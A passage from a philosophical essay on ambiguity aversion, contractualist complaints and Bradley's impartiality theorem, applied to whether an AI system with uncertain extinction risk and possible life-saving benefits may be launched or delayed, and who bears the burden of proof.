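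If the doctor has to fix both doses in advance, the objection seems mistaken. The Hurwicz rule applies to Ann's whole prospect, and her chance of recovery with two doses of the new medicine is between 50 and 100 percent. Compared with a known 50 percent chance, the uncertainty about the urn can only help her. The rule therefore ranks the two doses higher unless the worst case gets all the weight, in which case it ranks the options equally.

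The objection is stronger if the doctor chooses one dose at a time. Suppose she draws a red ball from the unknown urn. The chance that the next ball from that urn is also red could be anywhere from 1 to 100 percent. A cautious doctor prefers the familiar urn, where the chance is 50 percent, and so gives up a treatment that was at least as good when she started. Jabarian distinguishes a naive doctor, who does not think ahead and uses the familiar medicine twice, from a sophisticated one, who foresees her later caution and starts with the new medicine only because she will finish with the familiar one. Neither gets the best treatment for Ann. He concludes that nobody should base a theory of justice for a whole society on an attitude that leads to such choices.

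A defender of caution can answer that the doctor should choose a complete course of treatment at the start and keep to it. Likewise, regulators who apply worst-case reasoning to an AI programme should assess the whole sequence of tests and releases, because they may abandon a safe sequence if they judge each step separately. This answer works only if people can commit to a plan that they will later be tempted, out of caution, to drop.

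Jabarian also asks whose attitude to uncertainty should count. He sees no good reason to impose a doctor's caution on Ann if the doctor knows she is willing to take the uncertain treatment. For public decisions, he thinks planners should adopt citizens' attitude unless the planners have better information, and he notes that the same citizens may avoid uncertainty in some matters and seek it in others. When a launch risks a shared catastrophe, the dying man may welcome an uncertain gamble that the healthy woman dreads, and the government cannot give each of them the decision they prefer.

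### What a defender of caution must deny

According to Bradley, an impartial observer cannot let the two differ in this way. His theorem, which requires such an observer to be neutral towards uncertainty, also implies that the same distribution of well-being across possible states must be equally good for everyone. If a gamble between well-being levels of 10 and 0 is as good as a certain 4 for one person, it must be for everyone. The healthy woman and the dying man may still have different amounts at stake, but the observer cannot be more cautious for her than for him.

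The main step of the proof needs only two people and two urns. The known urn holds equal numbers of black and white balls, and the other holds them in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball from each urn. Jocelyn gets 1 if the ball she bets on is black, and Kit gets 1 if it is white.

| Prospect | Both black | Known urn black, unknown white | Known urn white, unknown black | Both white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
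| Known urn: Jocelyn | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Known urn: Kit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unknown urn: Jocelyn | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Unknown urn: Kit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If Jocelyn and Kit are both averse to ambiguity, both want to bet on the known urn. But whichever urn they use, one of them gets 1 and the other gets nothing in every possible state. An impartial observer doesn't care which of them gets the 1, so she finds the two options equally good in every state, and therefore equally good overall. Yet she is also supposed to prefer the option that is better for both of them, at least when the options are equally unequal. She cannot both be indifferent between the options and prefer the known urn, so ambiguity alone cannot make Jocelyn's and Kit's prospects worse.

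Bradley then extends the result to the observer's attitude. He replaces each outcome with an equally good one in which everybody has the same well-being. Since ambiguity makes no difference to any individual, and no inequality remains, ambiguity should make no difference to the observer either. This step matters most for extinction, because it concerns people who share one fate.

Anyone who wants public decisions to be cautious has to give up part of this framework.

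| Premise | What it requires | What becomes possible without it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome Anonymity | In any given state, it does not matter who has which level of well-being | Favouring particular people |
| State Dominance | An option that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall | Counting the fairness of people's chances, and their caution too |
| Pareto for reshuffled outcomes | If two options differ only in who gets what in each state, the observer respects what is better for everyone | Overruling cautious individuals when their risks cancel out |
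| Pareto for equal outcomes | If everyone fares equally well in each state, the observer respects what is better for everyone | Public caution about a shared fate that individuals' prospects do not justify |
| Completeness | The observer can rank any two options or call them equally good | Withholding judgement |

Giving up impartiality would be a strange way to defend caution, and it would make the launch harder to justify to anyone the favouritism disadvantaged.

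Ex ante contractualists have a reason to reject State Dominance. Suppose a doctor can give the only dose of a medicine to Jocelyn, or toss a coin between her and Kit. Either way, one person gets the dose, so an impartial observer who accepts State Dominance must find the two options equally good. A contractualist who compares prospects prefers the coin, because it halves Kit's complaint. Rowe and Voorhoeve also prefer giving each person an equal chance to giving one person the benefit.

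Rejecting State Dominance has a drawback even without ambiguity. In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey explains that, by a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, anyone who wants a preference for equality must choose between rationality and the Pareto principle. Ex ante egalitarians keep the principle and apply their concern for equality to people's expected well-being, but they no longer rank social options by expected social value.

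Bradley also points out that supporters of the leading theories that permit ambiguity aversion cannot easily drop State Dominance, because those theories all rely on it. They could keep it by counting fairness as part of a person's well-being, so that Kit is better off for having had a chance. But if well-being includes every benefit of having a chance, it should presumably include every harm of uncertainty too. Ordinary expected utility would then account for those harms without a special rule for ambiguity. A contractualist can reply that State Dominance is a sound principle for one person's prospects but not for comparing different people's complaints, because a gain to Jocelyn does not compensate Kit for a loss.

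For a danger like extinction, the most natural premise to deny may be the one about reshuffled outcomes. A government could then respect people's caution when they all share one fate, and set it aside when one person's loss is certain to be another's gain. Bradley thinks the case for the premise is fairly solid, since ignoring people's caution in the second case seems to treat the harm that uncertainty does them as morally irrelevant. That is a real objection for anyone who believes that uncertainty burdens individuals. Denying the premise is easier for someone who values caution only as protection against bad results, because the result for the group is certain when the risks cancel out.

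If we instead deny the premise about equal outcomes, society could be cautious about extinction even though no one's prospects, taken alone, give a reason for caution. A contractualist could hardly accept that, because contractualism requires every objection to come from an individual. Bradley also finds it unclear which morally relevant difference would justify it.

He leaves completeness for later work, noting that several philosophers think the right response to scarce evidence is to suspend judgement. Without completeness, an observer can say that neither launching nor holding back is better. The theorem then no longer applies, but someone still has to decide whether to launch.

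Another argument for caution starts from impartiality. Philosophers since Harsanyi and Rawls have asked what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who in society they would be. Stefánsson (2019), in *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that if such people may be averse to ambiguity, the thought experiment supports a version of egalitarianism. This argument will not persuade somebody who accepts all of Bradley's premises, because those premises rule out ambiguity aversion.

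### Three standards of justification

A company has to know which probabilities it may use to justify a launch, whatever attitude to uncertainty is correct. It might have to show that the launch is justifiable under every reasonable probability function, under at least one, or under those at the cautious end of the range. An act counts here as justifiable under a given probability function if the strongest complaint against it is no stronger than the strongest complaint against the alternative.

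The table applies each standard to the healthy woman and the dying man, with rapid progress driving both chances. The cautious end is the function that assigns the highest probability to a catastrophe.

| Years the cure would give him | His complaint against holding back | Justifiable at every probability | Justifiable at some probability | Justifiable at the cautious end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.03–0.9 years | Holding back | Holding back | Holding back |
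| 30 | 0.3–9 years | Neither | Either | Holding back |
| 45 | 0.45–13.5 years | Launch | Launch | Launch |

In the top and bottom rows, imprecision makes no difference, even though each complaint could be many times larger or smaller. The standards conflict only when we can't tell which complaint is stronger without knowing which probability is right.

Requiring justification at every reasonable probability protects people from a developer who picks a convenient figure. If the cure would give the man 30 years, the developer cannot justify the launch to the woman by assuming slow progress, because rapid progress is also a reasonable possibility. Likewise, a government that forbids the launch cannot justify the ban to the man by assuming rapid progress. Neither choice meets the standard, yet one of them has to be made. Classifying holding back as an omission rather than an act does not improve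 the man's prospects.

Justification at at least one reasonable probability has the opposite fault of permitting both choices, so whoever has the power to decide can do as they like. If the developer tells the woman that her complaint is weaker than the man's on one reasonable view, she can reply that it is stronger on another. The standard does forbid a launch that no reasonable probability would support, such as one where p ranges from 25 to 40 percent and people's threshold is 20 percent. It must also require the same probability function for everybody. Otherwise the developer could assume slow progress when talking to the woman and rapid progress when talking to the man, and compare a complaint of 0.04 years with one of 9 years.

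The cautious standard has the considerable advantage of giving an answer in every row. Its weakness is that it can guard against the risks of launching while neglecting the risks of delay. If both chances depend on the safety methods, the function that makes a catastrophe most probable also makes a cure least probable, so the man's complaint shrinks to 0.3 years while hers reaches 10. He could say that a cautious person would worry about letting him die while a safe system went unused.

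One might instead guard against the gravest complaint that anybody could have at any reasonable probability. If the cure is worth 30 years, the gravest complaint is still the woman's, at 10 years. If the cure were worth 35, the gravest would be the man's, at 10.5, and this form of caution would favour the launch. So a defender of the cautious standard has to say what people should be cautious about. To assume that the answer is the danger of a launch is to give people who will die without a launch less protection than people who might die because of it.

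### People harmed by delay and the burden of proof

If a company may launch only when the launch is justifiable at every reasonable probability, and holding back needs no justification, the burden of proof is on the company. If it may launch whenever some reasonable probability supports launching, the burden is on those who object. In the case of the man with a possible cure worth 30 years, the company must hold back under the first rule and may launch under the second.

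Bostrom rejects the idea that waiting is the safe default. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, not to Russian roulette, and says that giving extra weight to people who are worse off strengthens the case for going sooner. The surgery comparison fits the dying man, but it fits the healthy woman badly because the surgeon would also be operating on her, for somebody else's disease. Some older people object too. Häggström, who finds Bostrom's position abhorrent, was 58 when he wrote his reply, and he worries that AI might kill him before he reaches 65.

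In *Competing claims, risk and ambiguity*, Rowe defends the view that imposing a risk can harm a person by making her interests less secure, whether or not anything happens to her. This view gives one reason to ask more of the developer, because a launch makes the woman's life less secure, while holding back leaves the man's as insecure as his disease had already made it. That difference explains why the developer owes her a justification, but it does not show that nobody owes him one, especially if a government would be stopping other people from helping him.

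A second reason to place the burden on the developer is that it can test the system, open it to outside assessors and publish what they find, while neither the woman nor the man can do any of this. If the burden lay with those who object, a developer could keep the range wide by not investigating, and some figure in it would always support the launch. Placing the burden on the developer gives it a reason to narrow the range.

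The burden should also depend on the alternative. So far the man's complaint has been against never launching, but a developer can usually wait. Suppose that a year's delay would halve p without changing the chance of a cure. The woman's complaint against launching now instead of next year is then worth 0.02 to 5 years. A patient with a 10 percent chance of dying during the delay has a complaint against waiting worth 0.03 to 0.9 years. The woman's complaint is stronger unless rapid progress has a probability below a quarter of 1 percent, so the patient's complaint gives the developer almost no justification for refusing to wait.

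A man who will certainly die within the year, however, still has a complaint against the delay worth 0.3 to 9 years, which is stronger than hers at every value of f. Even at the bottom of the range, halving p would save about 4 million lives in expectation out of 8 billion. But if nobody may add complaints together, a single patient in his position could require the company to launch at once, although waiting would make billions of people safer. This implication is hard to accept, and it comes from the ban on adding complaints, not from imprecise probabilities. Contractualists can avoid it by letting enough expected deaths override one person's complaint, but they then need to know how many people are dying and how many of them a launch would probably save.

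The strongest case for putting the burden on developers therefore supports a limited delay, during which they gather evidence that could change the verdict. Governments that keep forbidding a launch also owe an explanation to people who are dying. They should be able to say what evidence would end the delay, who is looking for it, and why the danger they fear is still a reasonable possibility after each round of tests. If the range of probabilities narrows until the launch is justifiable at every probability left in it, refusing to launch needs to be justified instead.
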